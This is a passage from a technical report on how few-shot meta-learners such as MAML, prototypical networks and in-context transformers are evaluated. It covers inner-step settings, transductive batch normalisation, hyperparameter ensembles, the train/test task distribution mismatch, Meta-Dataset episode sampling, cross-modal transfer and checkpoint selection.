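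We can work out exactly what the first step does to a classifier if all the weights of its output layer start at zero. Let $\phi(x)$ be the features that enter this layer and $w_c$ the weights for class $c$. Every class begins with probability 1/N. The error signal has to pass through the output weights to reach earlier layers, and those weights are zero, so the first step changes only the output layer:

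$$w_c = \frac{\alpha}{NK}\Big(\sum_{s:\,y_s=c}\phi(x_s)-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{s}\phi(x_s)\Big)$$

The second sum is the same for every class, so the network predicts the class whose support features have the largest total dot product with $\phi(x)$, whatever the step size. After one step from zero, this network therefore classifies by similarity to the support pictures, much as matching networks do.

MAML's output layer normally starts with nonzero weights. *MAML is a Noisy Contrastive Learner in Classification* (2021) treats these initial weights as a source of interference, which extra inner steps help to offset. In its 5-way 1-shot experiments, first-order MAML converged more slowly with one inner step than with seven. When the researchers set the output layer to zero during training, the number of inner steps no longer affected how fast the model converged.

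### How many steps, and how large

Researchers often take more gradient steps at test time than the meta-learner took in training. The table gives the settings from three papers. Reptile, Nichol and colleagues' own method, takes several steps on a task and then moves the shared parameters part of the way towards the result. It uses the Adam optimiser for these inner steps, so its step sizes aren't directly comparable with the others in the table.

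| Source and dataset | Steps in training | Steps in testing | Step size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finn and colleagues, Omniglot 5-way | 1 | 3 | 0.4 |
| Finn and colleagues, Omniglot 20-way | 5 | 5 | 0.1 |
| Finn and colleagues, miniImageNet | 5 | 10 | 0.01 |
| Guiroy and colleagues, Omniglot | 5 | 5 | 0.1 |
| Guiroy and colleagues, miniImageNet | 5 | 5 | 0.01 |
| Nichol and colleagues, Omniglot 5-way | 5 | 50 | 0.001 |
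| Nichol and colleagues, Omniglot 20-way | 10 | 50 | 0.0005 |
| Nichol and colleagues, miniImageNet | 8 | 50 | 0.001 |

Extra gradient steps can help even a network trained to do well after only one. Finn and colleagues trained a network this way to fit sine curves. With five support points, its mean squared error was 0.67 after one step, 0.38 after five and 0.35 after ten. The error of a conventionally pretrained network fell only from 2.41 to 2.19 by the tenth step.

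*Faster Optimization-Based Meta-Learning Adaptation Phase* (Khabarlak, 2022) includes a similar curve for classification accuracy on CIFAR-FS, a few-shot benchmark of small colour photographs. The gradient steps could update every layer.

| Test-time steps | 2-way 1-shot | 2-way 5-shot | 5-way 1-shot | 5-way 5-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.3% | 86.0% | 36.8% | 20.4% |
| 3 | 76.6% | 87.2% | 49.3% | 70.0% |
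| 5 | 77.0% | 87.4% | 51.6% | 70.2% |
| 10 | 77.2% | 87.6% | 51.7% | 70.3% |

On 5-way tasks, the 5-shot learner is at chance after one gradient step and scores below the 1-shot learner, but from three steps on it is far ahead. Testing only after one step would therefore give a misleading comparison. Khabarlak calls ten steps the default but doesn't specify the number used in meta-training, which would help explain the low accuracy at one step. Beyond five steps, accuracy barely changes, while computing time grows in proportion to the number of steps.

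At least one version of MAML works reasonably well with a single inner step. *How to train your MAML* (2018) introduced MAML++, a modified algorithm that scored 51.05% on 1-shot miniImageNet with one step and 52.15% with five. Accuracy did not rise steadily with the number of steps, as it was 51.49% with two, 51.11% with three and 51.65% with four.

The step size matters just as much. *Meta-Dataset* (2019) revised its published results for first-order MAML after an outside suggestion to try larger inner steps. The best step size was about 0.1, ten times the previous choice, and it raised the scores significantly. Comparisons based on the original results would therefore have underrated MAML. Proto-MAML, a related method with a better starting point for each new task, did best with much smaller steps of 0.0054 or 0.02, depending on the training data. The step size can also change between steps.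 Finn and colleagues got better results in their reinforcement-learning tests by halving it after the first step.

The last choice is which parameters the inner steps may change. Finn and colleagues tried a variant that attached a few free parameters to the network's input and let the inner steps change only those. It scored 94.9% on 5-way 1-shot Omniglot, against 98.7% when the steps could change every parameter, and it learned almost nothing on the running robot. Restricting the updates does not always lower the score. *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?* (2019) found that freezing layers at test time did no harm, and freezing one middle layer raised Khabarlak's score from 20.4% to 53.1%.

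### Batch normalisation lets queries help each other

So far each query has had its own separate prediction. MAML's published scores don't work that way, because its networks use batch normalisation, a layer that rescales each internal value $a$ using the mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ over a batch of pictures:

$$a' = \gamma\,\frac{a-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}+\delta$$

The network learns $\gamma$ and $\delta$, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. An ordinary classifier keeps running averages of $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ during training and uses them at test time, so the label it predicts for a picture doesn't depend on the other pictures in the batch. Finn and colleagues instead computed both statistics from all the query pictures together. This makes the procedure transductive, meaning that each prediction depends on the other queries. The tester therefore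 scores $A(S,X_Q)(x)$ rather than $A(S)(x)$, where $X_Q$ is the set of unlabelled query pictures.

Unlabelled pictures can be informative because test episodes usually contain equal numbers from every class. In the earlier example with two bell curves at −1 and +1, the mean of a large balanced batch of queries is close to zero, which is where the boundary should be. A learner that put its boundary there would raise its 1-shot accuracy from 74.7% to the 78.8% calculated earlier. But if all the queries came from one class, the batch mean would lie in the middle of that class, and accuracy would drop to 50%.

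Nichol and colleagues measured the effect of transduction on Reptile. In the version without transduction, they computed the batch-normalisation statistics from the support examples plus a single query example.

| 5-way or 20-way test | Without transduction | With transduction |
|---|---|---|
| miniImageNet, 5-way 1-shot | 47.07% | 49.97% |
| miniImageNet, 5-way 5-shot | 62.74% | 65.99% |
| Omniglot, 5-way 1-shot | 95.39% | 97.68% |
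| Omniglot, 5-way 5-shot | 98.90% | 99.48% |
| Omniglot, 20-way 1-shot | 88.14% | 89.43% |
| Omniglot, 20-way 5-shot | 96.65% | 97.12% |

The gain on miniImageNet is about three points, enough to reverse a ranking. MAML's transductive 48.70% is above Reptile's 47.07% but below its 49.97%, and only the second comparison is like for like. (MAML's margin of error was 1.84 points, so neither comparison is decisive.)

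Bronskill, Gordon and colleagues (2020) showed in *TaskNorm* that transductive networks can fail badly when the queries are not all given together. When they gave the queries one at a time to first-order MAML trained with transductive normalisation, accuracy fell from 98.4% to 21.6% on 5-way 1-shot Omniglot, and from 45.5% to 26.9% on miniImageNet. Giving it the queries one class at a time had the same effect. The higher scores are therefore irrelevant to someone who wants to classify a single photograph.

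Simply going back to running averages doesn't work. In Bronskill and colleagues' tests it left MAML at chance in every setting, because the averages come from all the training tasks together and may not suit any one of them. Computing the statistics from the support set alone does much better, at 91.8% on Omniglot and 41.6% on miniImageNet, but five pictures give noisy estimates. Their remedy, TaskNorm, blends the support statistics ($\mu_S$, $\sigma_S^2$) with statistics from the one picture that the layer is normalising ($\mu_x$, $\sigma_x^2$):

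$$\mu = \lambda\mu_S+(1-\lambda)\mu_x$$

$$\sigma^2 = \lambda\big(\sigma_S^2+(\mu_S-\mu)^2\big)+(1-\lambda)\big(\sigma_x^2+(\mu_x-\mu)^2\big)$$

The weight $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1, and the network learns during meta-training how it should depend on the size of the support set. With more than about 25 support examples, $\lambda$ is generally close to 1. No query affects another, so queries can be processed singly or together with the same results. The best version of TaskNorm scored 94.4% on Omniglot and 42.4% on miniImageNet. At five shots on miniImageNet it scored 58.7%, one point below the transductive score of 59.7%.

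Transduction isn't always an advantage. On Meta-Dataset, where support sets are larger and classes can be unbalanced, Bronskill and colleagues ranked normalisation methods on each of 13 datasets using CNAPs, a meta-learner that adapts without gradient steps. TaskNorm had an average rank of 2.4 and transductive normalisation 3.9, where 1 is best. On the smaller benchmarks, prototypical networks were much less sensitive than MAML to the choice of normalisation method. Bronskill and colleagues asked that papers label transductive methods as such. This seems the least that papers should do, given that a single MAML network can score either 98% or 22%.

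### Flat solutions and aligned paths

Guiroy and colleagues asked in 2019 whether any property of the path from the shared parameters to the adapted ones is associated with a high score. They trained MAML, first-order MAML and a fine-tuning baseline on Omniglot and miniImageNet, five times for each setting. After every epoch of 500 outer updates, they adapted the shared parameters to a set of test tasks and compared the average query accuracy with several geometric measurements.

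The first of these was flatness. A popular hypothesis in ordinary supervised learning is that a network generalises better if its training loss changes only slowly around the solution. Guiroy and colleagues measured the sharpness of an adapted solution by the spectral norm of the Hessian of the support loss (the Hessian's largest eigenvalue in absolute value), averaged over 60 fixed test tasks. In all the MAML settings, the solutions became sharper up to a peak and then flatter.

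In the overtrained run of first-order MAML on 5-way 1-shot miniImageNet, described earlier, the solutions kept getting flatter as query accuracy declined. Guiroy and colleagues had hoped to see them become sharper.

The form of the loss may explain this. The second derivatives of cross-entropy with respect to the network's outputs are terms like $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is a predicted probability, and these shrink to zero as the probabilities of the correct support labels approach 1. A network that fits its five support pictures more closely will therefore tend to reach flatter solutions, whether or not it can classify new pictures. The fine-tuning baseline also fits this explanation, since its support loss after adaptation rose during training and its solutions became sharper.

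The second measurement was alignment. For each task, Guiroy and colleagues took the direction from the shared parameters to the adapted ones,

$$d_i = \frac{\theta_i^{(T)}-\theta}{\lVert\theta_i^{(T)}-\theta\rVert}$$

and averaged the inner product $d_i^\top d_j$ over pairs of tasks, using 500 tasks per epoch. The result is 1 if all tasks pull the parameters the same way and 0 if their directions are unrelated. In the overtrained setting, where flatness had failed, alignment was higher when query accuracy was higher. The other settings showed a similar pattern, though in some of them the relationship was "less linear". The baseline's directions were almost perpendicular to each other, and its accuracy was much lower. The distance from $\theta$ to the adapted parameters, by contrast, grew throughout MAML's training and didn't reflect accuracy.

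One weakness of comparing directions in parameter space is that swapping two neurons changes the parameters without changing what the network computes. Guiroy and colleagues therefore tried a simpler measure, the average inner product $g_i^\top g_j$ of the tasks' support gradients at $\theta$. They used one inner step in both training and testing, and the measure tracked accuracy consistently across settings.

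For independently drawn tasks, the average of $g_i^\top g_j$ equals $\lVert\mathbb{E}[g]\rVert^2$, the squared length of the mean gradient. It measures the part of the first step that all tasks share. The finding is puzzling because the shared part doesn't depend on the task. If every task moved the parameters by the same vector, all tasks would end up with the same classifier, and its accuracy would be at chance. So the correlation between alignment and accuracy must break down somewhere between the observed values and that extreme.

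A correlation along a training run is also limited evidence, because neighbouring points are almost the same network measured twice. A hundred epochs from each of five runs are therefore closer to five observations than to five hundred. Any two quantities that mostly rise during training will also correlate, even if neither affects the other. Training curves are more useful for ruling claims out. One run in which the solutions keep getting flatter while accuracy falls is enough to show that flatness is not a reliable measure of accuracy during meta-training. Flatness could still be useful for choosing between separately trained networks that fit their support sets equally well.

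To go beyond correlation, Guiroy and colleagues changed the alignment directly by adding a regulariser to MAML. The regulariser computes the average direction over the training tasks in a batch, then nudges each task's adapted parameters towards it before the outer update. On 20-way 1-shot Omniglot, accuracy rose from 94.05% to 95.38%, averaged over five trials of 600 test tasks each, which reduced the error rate by a little over a fifth.

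This is better evidence than the curves, but it comes from a single setting. Finn and colleagues had reported 95.8% for plain MAML on the same kind of task, so the regulariser may have made up for a weak baseline rather than improved on the best available version of MAML.

### Choosing the settings for a new task

The discussion above takes the number and size of the gradient steps as given, but a person with five labelled photographs has to choose them. In *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers have usually made this choice look easier than it is. Their benchmark, FewTrans, scores large pretrained networks fine-tuned on few-shot tasks. These networks were not trained on episodes, but the measure is still query accuracy after adaptation, averaged over many tasks.

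Luo and colleagues took ten 1-shot tasks from EuroSAT, a dataset of satellite images, and looked for the best settings for each, using the same pretrained network, DINOv2-small. The best number of epochs (passes over the support set) ranged from 15 to 40. The best learning rate (step size) varied by a factor of 25 for the pretrained layers and by a factor of 20 for the new output layer. Some of this variation is probably noise, since luck affects which of many settings scores highest on a finite query set. But the choice clearly matters, because accuracy on a single task ranged from around 20% to over 60% across the learning rates they tried.

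The settings that give the best average accuracy differ between datasets, so settings chosen by averaging over tasks from one dataset may not be best for another. Adapting to frames from videos of human actions worked best with 10 epochs, and to photographs of plant diseases with 50.

Researchers usually tune the settings on a large labelled validation set from the target dataset, or use defaults already tuned for that dataset. Luo and colleagues call this the "validation set illusion". Anyone who had hundreds of extra labelled images would train on them, and the problem would no longer be few-shot. Developers of meta-learners can partly avoid this problem by choosing $T$ and $\alpha$ on validation tasks built from other classes. In miniImageNet, though, those classes come from the same collection as the test classes, so the chosen settings may not suit tasks from elsewhere.

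Cross-validation would need no extra labels. It divides the support set into parts, adapts on all but one, checks the result on the remaining part and repeats this for each part. It is impossible at one shot, because holding out a class's only picture leaves none of that class to adapt on. At five shots, five-fold cross-validation adapts on four pictures per class and checks on one, so it gives a noisy estimate of 4-shot rather than 5-shot accuracy. Luo and colleagues found that settings chosen this way did worse than the settings that were best on average for the dataset, especially with few shots.

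Their solution is to avoid choosing. The hyperparameter ensemble adapts the network separately with each of $M$ settings from a grid and averages the resulting class scores:

$$\bar f(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} f(x;\theta_j)$$

where $\theta_j$ are the parameters after adaptation with setting $j$. The prediction is the class with the highest average. To place the grid, Luo and colleagues find the best average settings on a separate dataset, then also try five times and one fifth of each learning rate. For the epochs, they add 10 to the best number and use one third, two thirds and all of the total.

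They tested a grid of nine learning-rate pairs on 50 1-shot tasks from each of two datasets:

| | Worst single setting | Mean of the nine | Best single setting | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | 42.48% | 59.98% | 71.01% | 70.21% |
| Aircraft | 60.45% | 61.40% | 61.92% | 63.39% |

On EuroSAT, three of the nine settings scored below 46%, yet the ensemble scored within a point of the best setting. Widening or narrowing the grid made little difference across the ten datasets. These results are a strong practical argument for the ensemble when a user can't tell in advance which settings are good.

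The ensemble score is harder to interpret as a measurement. Luo and colleagues say that the ensemble also penalises methods that are sensitive to their settings. They report a correlation of 0.38 between a method's sensitivity and the gap between its best single score and its ensemble score, which accounts for only about 14% of the variation in the gap. On Aircraft the gap is negative because the ensemble scored higher than any single network in it. The ensemble score therefore mixes a penalty for sensitivity with a bonus for averaging. It is also the score of a different learning algorithm, because $A$ now includes the grid, so somebody who deploys a single fine-tuned network shouldn't expect to match it.

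The ensemble repeats the work of adaptation for each setting. Luo and colleagues describe a grid of nine settings in one place and 27 in another, where it also covers the number of epochs. They report that 600 tasks take 13.3 hours on one graphics card with full fine-tuning, or about 80 seconds per task, and 5.5 hours with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights. Running the settings one after another needs no more memory than running one, and several cards can split the work because the settings are independent.

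## Which tasks the average is taken over

Even when the adaptation rule is fixed, a score depends on which tasks the tester draws. Papers on meta-learning usually build training tasks and test tasks from separate classes, while stating that both come from a single task distribution, $p(\mathcal{T})$. On miniImageNet, for example, no test task contains any of the 64 training classes. If both groups came from one distribution, the training classes should keep appearing in the test tasks.

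Setlur, Li and Smith, in *Two Sides of Meta-Learning Evaluation* (2021), examined this mismatch and measured some of its effects. They call an evaluation in-distribution if the test tasks come from the same distribution as the training tasks, and out-of-distribution otherwise. By that definition, most few-shot image benchmarks are out-of-distribution. Their appendix quotes three papers that assume a single distribution but report results mainly on such benchmarks. In one, Rajeswaran and colleagues draw the training tasks and the new task at deployment from the same $P(\mathcal{T})$. Many theoretical guarantees depend on the same assumption.

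### Why separate classes imply separate distributions

Setlur and colleagues argue by contradiction. Suppose that a single distribution produced all the tasks, each independently of the others. It would have to cover a pool of $L$ classes that includes both the training and the test classes. If every class in the pool is equally likely to appear, then $M$ independent N-way tasks contain on average

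$$L\left[1-\left(1-\frac{N}{L}\right)^{M}\right]$$

different classes, because $(1-N/L)^M$ is the chance that a given class never appears.

Researchers usually train on more than a thousand tasks. A thousand 5-way tasks drawn from a pool of 100 classes would almost certainly include all 100, and a thousand drawn from a pool of 100,000 would include about 4,900. But miniImageNet's training tasks include only 64 classes, however many tasks the researcher draws, and its test tasks use none of those 64. The training and test tasks are therefore not drawn from the same pool of classes.

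The appendix extends the argument to unequal class probabilities, as long as no class is too rare. If the test classes were extremely rare, that would explain why they are missing from the training tasks, but they would also be missing from nearly all the test tasks, so the assumption would still fail.

miniImageNet's classes are split at random, as photographs usually are in ordinary machine learning. But the average is taken over tasks, and splitting the classes at random does not split the tasks at random. There are about 75 million sets of five classes among miniImageNet's 100. A set drawn at random contains 3.2 of the 64 training classes on average. Only one set in 200 contains no training classes, and every miniImageNet test task uses such a set.

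A better version of the reply treats the classes as random draws. Suppose someone draws 100 classes independently from a huge population of object categories, then randomly assigns 64 to training and 20 to testing. Before we know which classes were drawn, a training task and a test task have the same distribution, since each consists of five random categories. The argument by contradiction doesn't apply to this version because that argument assumes independent tasks. Here, millions of training tasks reuse the same 64 classes, and at most 12 tasks can be chosen without any two sharing a class.

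I.i.d. sampling of classes therefore justifies reading a miniImageNet score as an estimate of accuracy on new classes from the same population. Setlur and colleagues read scores this way when they check how much a comparison depends on which 20 test classes were drawn. I.i.d. sampling of classes does not justify treating each training task as a separate piece of evidence. The justification also does not apply to tieredImageNet or FC-100 (a benchmark of small photographs), because their designers deliberately kept related classes on the same side of the split.

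The names for these situations vary between papers. In 2022, Guiroy and colleagues used "out-of-distribution" only for target tasks from another dataset, and Woerner and colleagues call miniImageNet "in-domain". Readers therefore can't tell from the label alone whether the classes were new.

### Rankings that reverse

In-distribution accuracy matters in some applications, such as federated learning, where a shared model learns across many people's devices and each new user brings a new task of the same general kind. Setlur and colleagues built a test of this from FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters from about 3,500 writers. Each writer is one task, so a new task has unfamiliar handwriting but familiar characters. A random split assigns 2,509 writers to training and 538 each to validation and testing.

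Setlur and colleagues' other in-distribution test used Zappos, a collection of shoe photographs. Each task represents a shopper who likes shoes with two particular attributes, and the learner must separate shoes that have both from shoes that don't. They drew training and test tasks from the same distribution over pairs of 36 attributes, but 16 pairs in the test tasks were missing from the 1,000 training tasks. An in-distribution test can therefore include tasks that were absent from training, as long as they are drawn from the same distribution.

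They compared four meta-learners: prototypical networks, first-order MAML, and two from the MetaOptNet family, which fit a linear classifier to the support embeddings. One of these uses ridge regression and the other uses a support vector machine (SVM).

| Method | FEMNIST, 1-shot | Zappos, 5-shot, 1,000 training tasks | Zappos, 5-shot, 50 training tasks | miniImageNet, 5-way 5-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
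| Prototypical networks | 94.72% | 86.58% | 77.67% | 76.22% |
| Ridge regression | 94.71% | 85.56% | 74.75% | 77.20% |
| SVM | 94.22% | 85.12% | 74.06% | 77.72% |
| First-order MAML | – | 80.14% | 69.85% | 75.96% |

(First-order MAML has no FEMNIST score because the number of classes varies between writers and its output layer has a fixed size.)

Prototypical networks are best on both in-distribution datasets but third on miniImageNet, where the order of the top three is reversed. The FEMNIST ranking is weak evidence, because the scores differ by half a point and have margins of error of over 0.4 points. Prototypical networks have a much clearer lead on Zappos, where they beat the SVM by 3.6 points with 50 training tasks. On miniImageNet, they trail it by 1.5 points.

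The whole reversal can't be attributed to the change from in-distribution to out-of-distribution tasks, because Shoes and miniImageNet differ in many other ways. Setlur and colleagues' results suggest that these other differences matter. When they tested on shoe attributes absent from training, the 5-shot scores were 74.67% for prototypical networks, 73.50% for ridge regression, 72.84% for the SVM and 68.12% for first-order MAML. The order was the same as before, even though the tasks were now out-of-distribution.

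Experiments that keep the dataset fixed give better evidence. For each of miniImageNet's training classes, Setlur and colleagues found about 700 unused images in ImageNet and built fresh tasks from them. For tieredImageNet, FC-100 and CIFAR-FS, they set aside about a fifth of each training class's images for these tasks. They then tested the same trained model on the fresh tasks and on tasks from new classes. On miniImageNet, accuracy was roughly 89–95% on fresh tasks from the training classes and 75–81% on tasks from new classes.

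The rankings still changed between the two scores. On fresh tasks from the training classes, the four meta-learners ranked in the same order as on FEMNIST and Zappos. Two other methods were pretrained by ordinary supervised learning, and one of them also had some episodic training. Both beat many of the meta-learners on new classes but didn't beat the best of them on the training classes.

Some training choices also raised one score and lowered the other:

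- Prototypical networks trained on 20-way miniImageNet tasks did better on new classes than those trained on 5-way tasks, but worse on fresh tasks from the training classes. Snell and colleagues' advice to train with more classes than the test uses may therefore be good advice only for new classes.
- On FC-100, first-order MAML did better on new classes with a learning rate of 0.005, and better on the training classes with 0.01.
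- On CIFAR-FS, giving each training class the same support pictures in every episode helped three methods on new classes. It hurt all three on the training classes, which isn't surprising, because the learner practises on far less varied support sets.

Setlur and colleagues conclude that a method that does better on new classes but worse on the training classes has "in some sense failed to learn the essence" of its training tasks. I think this is too harsh. A network can do well on new tasks about foxes because it learned a detailed representation of foxes in training, and it could be sensible to give up some of that detail for more general features. Which method is better depends on whether users will apply it to the training classes or to new ones.

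### From fresh tasks to new modalities

A meta-learner can meet target tasks at several distances from its training tasks. The table lists them by what is new.

| What is new | Example | Question the score answers |
|---|---|---|
| The pictures | Unused photographs of miniImageNet's training classes | How well does it handle more tasks like those it practised on? |
| The classes | miniImageNet's 20 test classes | Can it learn unfamiliar categories from a familiar kind of picture? |
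| The dataset | Traffic signs, after training on other collections | Does it still work when the pictures come from elsewhere? |
| The modality | Film reviews or music, after training on images | Does its way of using examples carry over to another kind of data? |

The boundaries between these kinds of task aren't sharp, because new classes from the same dataset can be more or less similar to the training classes. *Meta-Dataset* splits the ImageNet classes into 712 for training, 158 for validation and 130 for testing. All the validation classes are carnivores, and all the test classes are devices, such as tools and instruments. A learner that has seen no devices in training faces a bigger change at test time than one whose test classes were chosen at random.

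Meta-Dataset also tests learners on datasets they didn't train on. Two of its ten datasets, traffic signs and the everyday scenes of MSCOCO, are used only for evaluation. Later work added MNIST's digits and the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. *Cross-domain Few-shot Learning with Task-specific Adapters* (2021) describes the resulting protocol, in which eight datasets contribute training classes and five are unseen. In an alternative version, the learner trains only on ImageNet and the other 12 datasets are unseen. The same test episode of bird images may therefore measure accuracy on new classes under the first protocol and accuracy on a new dataset under the second.

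### How Meta-Dataset draws an episode

Because Meta-Dataset's episodes vary in size, its sampling procedure determines much of what the average means. It proceeds as follows.

1. Pick one of the datasets, each with equal probability. All classes in an episode come from that dataset.
2. Pick the classes. For most datasets, the number of classes is equally likely to be anything from 5 up to 50, or up to the number available if that is smaller. For Omniglot, the procedure first picks an alphabet, then draws the number of classes in the same way, up to the number of characters in that alphabet, and picks that many of its characters at random. For ImageNet, it picks a node in the hierarchy of concepts and uses the classes below it, or a random 50 of them if there are more.
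3. Set the number of query pictures, which is the same for every class and at most 10. About half of each class's pictures must remain available for the support set.
4. Set the total size of the support set. Each class can offer up to 100 of its remaining pictures. The procedure multiplies what is on offer by a random fraction between 0 and 1 and caps the total at 500.
5. Divide the support set between the classes, with at least one picture each. Classes with more pictures in the dataset tend to get more, with some random variation.

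Suppose an episode has ten classes with 60 pictures each. Setting aside 10 queries per class leaves 500 pictures available for the support set. If the random fraction is 0.2, the support set gets 100 of these, perhaps 6 from one class and 15 from another. All fractions are equally likely, so only a tenth of such episodes would average five or fewer support pictures per class. A Meta-Dataset score therefore reflects learning from dozens of examples at least as much as learning from one or two.

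The hierarchical sampling also affects difficulty. Classes under a low node in the ImageNet hierarchy are closely related and hard to tell apart, while those under a higher node are more varied. Omniglot tasks are similarly harder when all the characters come from one alphabet than when alphabets are mixed, as is usual. The same learner can therefore have different Omniglot accuracy on Meta-Dataset and the standard test, even when both use the same characters.

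Chance accuracy varies too. It is 2% in a 50-way episode but never below 14% on the texture dataset, which has only seven test classes, so a higher score on textures than on birds wouldn't show that the learner is better at textures.

### How much each dataset counts

Papers using the 13-dataset protocol typically test on 600 tasks per dataset and report an average for each dataset. A plain mean of these averages counts every dataset equally, so Textures, with seven test classes, has as much influence as ImageNet, with 130.

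The choice of datasets can change such a mean even when the learner stays the same. Suppose a learner scores 80% on each of the eight datasets it trained on and 60% on every other dataset. Its mean is 76.0% over the original ten datasets and 72.3% over the later thirteen, because a larger share of the thirteen are unseen. Taking the mean of the seen datasets and the mean of the unseen ones, then averaging the two, would give 70% in both cases.

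None of these weightings is correct in general. Equal weights make sense for someone who has no idea which dataset the next task will resemble, but a museum that only classifies fungi needs only the fungi score. Reporting each dataset separately lets readers apply their own weights, which matters because the best method can depend on the target. Setlur and colleagues mention two papers, by Arnold and Sha and by Triantafillou and colleagues, in which methods that did better under one degree of shift did worse under another.

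### Training on images, testing on text and audio

Woerner and colleagues tested the largest change in the table. Their meta-learner, TAIL, is a transformer that reads labelled examples and queries, then predicts the queries' labels without gradient steps. They trained it only on image tasks, then tested it on classifying IMDB film reviews as positive or negative and GTZAN audio clips by music genre.

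A transformer built for images can't process a written review directly, so each kind of data has its own pretrained encoder, whose weights stay frozen. The encoder turns each image, text or recording into a list of numbers. TAIL places these numbers at random positions in a longer list and rearranges them in each training episode. This keeps the transformer from relying on what a position means for images, so it has to use relations between examples, such as which of them are alike.

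| Method | Reviews, 5-shot | Reviews, 1-shot | Music, 5-shot | Music, 1-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 89.33% | 85.32% | 38.02% | 29.58% |
| ProtoHead | 88.92% | 83.86% | 54.74% | 39.09% |
| GPICL | 50.88% | 50.31% | 20.03% | 19.98% |
| TAIL | 89.62% | 84.87% | 55.33% | 40.63% |

The linear probe trains a new linear classifier on each support set, and ProtoHead applies the nearest-prototype rule. Neither is meta-trained. GPICL is an earlier transformer that Woerner and colleagues trained on the same image tasks. Chance accuracy is 50% on the reviews and 20% on the music, so GPICL's training on images did not transfer to either.

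TAIL clearly transferred something from images to reviews, but it beats ProtoHead, which has nothing to transfer, by only 0.6 to 1.5 points. Most of TAIL's accuracy on reviews must therefore come from the text encoder, which was trained on plenty of text. The result shows that a rule for using labelled examples, learned on images, works about as well on other data as a good hand-written rule, but not that training on images teaches a system about text.

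TAIL's scores on images also vary widely with the target dataset. On 5-way 1-shot tasks it reached 98.8% on miniImageNet, 89.4% on aircraft and 70.3% on blood cells. On chest X-rays it reached 22.2%, barely above chance, and no other method did much better. The miniImageNet score isn't comparable with the older scores in this report's earlier tables, because TAIL's training data included ImageNet, which contains miniImageNet.

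Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RepICL*, noted that Woerner and colleagues used only one dataset and one encoder for each new modality. The *RepICL* benchmark, RepShiftBench, pairs 59 datasets with 62 pretrained encoders of the matching modality, for 1,218 combinations across text, images and audio. It has separate scores for unseen datasets, unseen encoders, both together, and a modality absent from meta-training. All episodes are 5-way 5-shot. The table gives the scores for unseen modalities.

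| Method | Text unseen | Audio unseen | Images unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoHead | 64.41% | 48.41% | 80.88% |
| Logistic regression | 69.62% | 54.46% | 82.38% |
| TAIL, reproduced | 62.23% | 45.67% | 79.31% |
| RepICL-I | 70.10% | 55.14% | 83.26% |
| RepICL-T | 73.26% | 55.62% | 85.69% |

On this broader set of tasks, the reproduced TAIL scored lower than even ProtoHead. Logistic regression, fitted from scratch to the 25 support examples of each episode, beat every earlier in-context learner in all 12 settings of the benchmark. TAIL's scores here suggest that its small lead on two datasets was not typical. They don't directly contradict Woerner and colleagues' results, because Liu and colleagues trained TAIL on their own tasks and adjusted the scale of its inputs.

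RepICL, Liu and colleagues' own method, finds the main directions in which each episode's encoded examples vary and rescales the examples to have the same spread in each direction, then passes them to a transformer. RepICL-I computes the rescaling from the support set alone and beats logistic regression in all 12 settings, though only by 0.30 to 1.26 points. RepICL-T also uses the unlabelled queries, which come in equal numbers from each class, so its larger gains have the usual limits of transductive methods.

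Test tasks that differ more from the training tasks don't necessarily produce lower scores. When images were the unseen modality, RepICL-I scored 83.26% on them, but only 59.19% on unseen datasets of text and audio, the modalities it had trained on, because the image tasks were easier. A difference in accuracy between two sets of test tasks therefore can't be attributed to novelty alone. Comparing the meta-learner with logistic regression on the same episodes is more informative, because the difficulty is the same and only the meta-learner has had meta-training.

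The average also depends on how tasks are weighted. Liu and colleagues average over all encoder–dataset pairs within each setting, then weight the four settings equally. Within a setting, a modality with many encoders counts for more because it supplies more pairs.

### Choosing a checkpoint with the wrong tasks

The choice of target also affects which model a researcher tests. Researchers save copies of the shared parameters, called checkpoints, during meta-training and usually keep the one with the highest accuracy on validation tasks. This works well in ordinary supervised learning because validation and test examples come from the same distribution, but in few-shot benchmarks the validation classes differ from the test classes.

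Setlur and colleagues saved a checkpoint after every epoch and ranked the checkpoints twice, by validation accuracy and by accuracy on the test classes. They compared the two rankings with Kendall's rank correlation,

$$\rho = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

which is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was consistently higher on the in-distribution Zappos tasks than on the standard benchmarks. On CIFAR-FS and FC-100 it was weak for every method.

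In one run of prototypical networks on miniImageNet, test accuracy began to fall after epoch 30, while validation accuracy generally kept rising. Over the checkpoints from then on, the correlation between the two was about −0.12, so ranking checkpoints by validation accuracy put only 44% of pairs in the right order, slightly worse than chance.

The loss in accuracy is a more useful measure than rank correlation, because a low correlation does no harm if all the checkpoints are equally good. On FC-100, choosing the checkpoint by validation accuracy instead of test accuracy lowered test accuracy by 1.2 points for ridge regression, 1.1 for the SVM, 0.9 for first-order MAML and 0.7 for prototypical networks. The best achievable scores of these methods often differ by less than 1.5 points, so a poor choice of checkpoint could change their order. These losses are probably slight overestimates,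 because the checkpoint that scores highest on a finite set of test tasks does so partly by luck.

A checkpoint can also be chosen by its accuracy on fresh tasks from the training classes. For prototypical networks on tieredImageNet, this accuracy rose together with accuracy on new classes, so this method would have given a nearly optimal checkpoint. On CIFAR-FS, it would have done worse than using the usual validation tasks. After the learning rate dropped at epoch 20, the SVM kept improving on its training classes while getting worse on new ones. A researcher without target tasks can't tell in advance which case applies.

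### Stopping when activations diverge

The problem is worse when the target tasks come from a different dataset. Guiroy and colleagues' 2022 method, activation-based early stopping, uses a small amount of information about the target, the unlabelled support images of a single target task, which number five in a 5-way 1-shot task.

The method works on the activations, the values that a network's hidden layers compute for a picture. It assumes that training on the source tasks helps with the target tasks up to some point, after which the network becomes too specialised. During training, the activations for source and target pictures should therefore change in similar ways until that point, then start to move in opposite directions.

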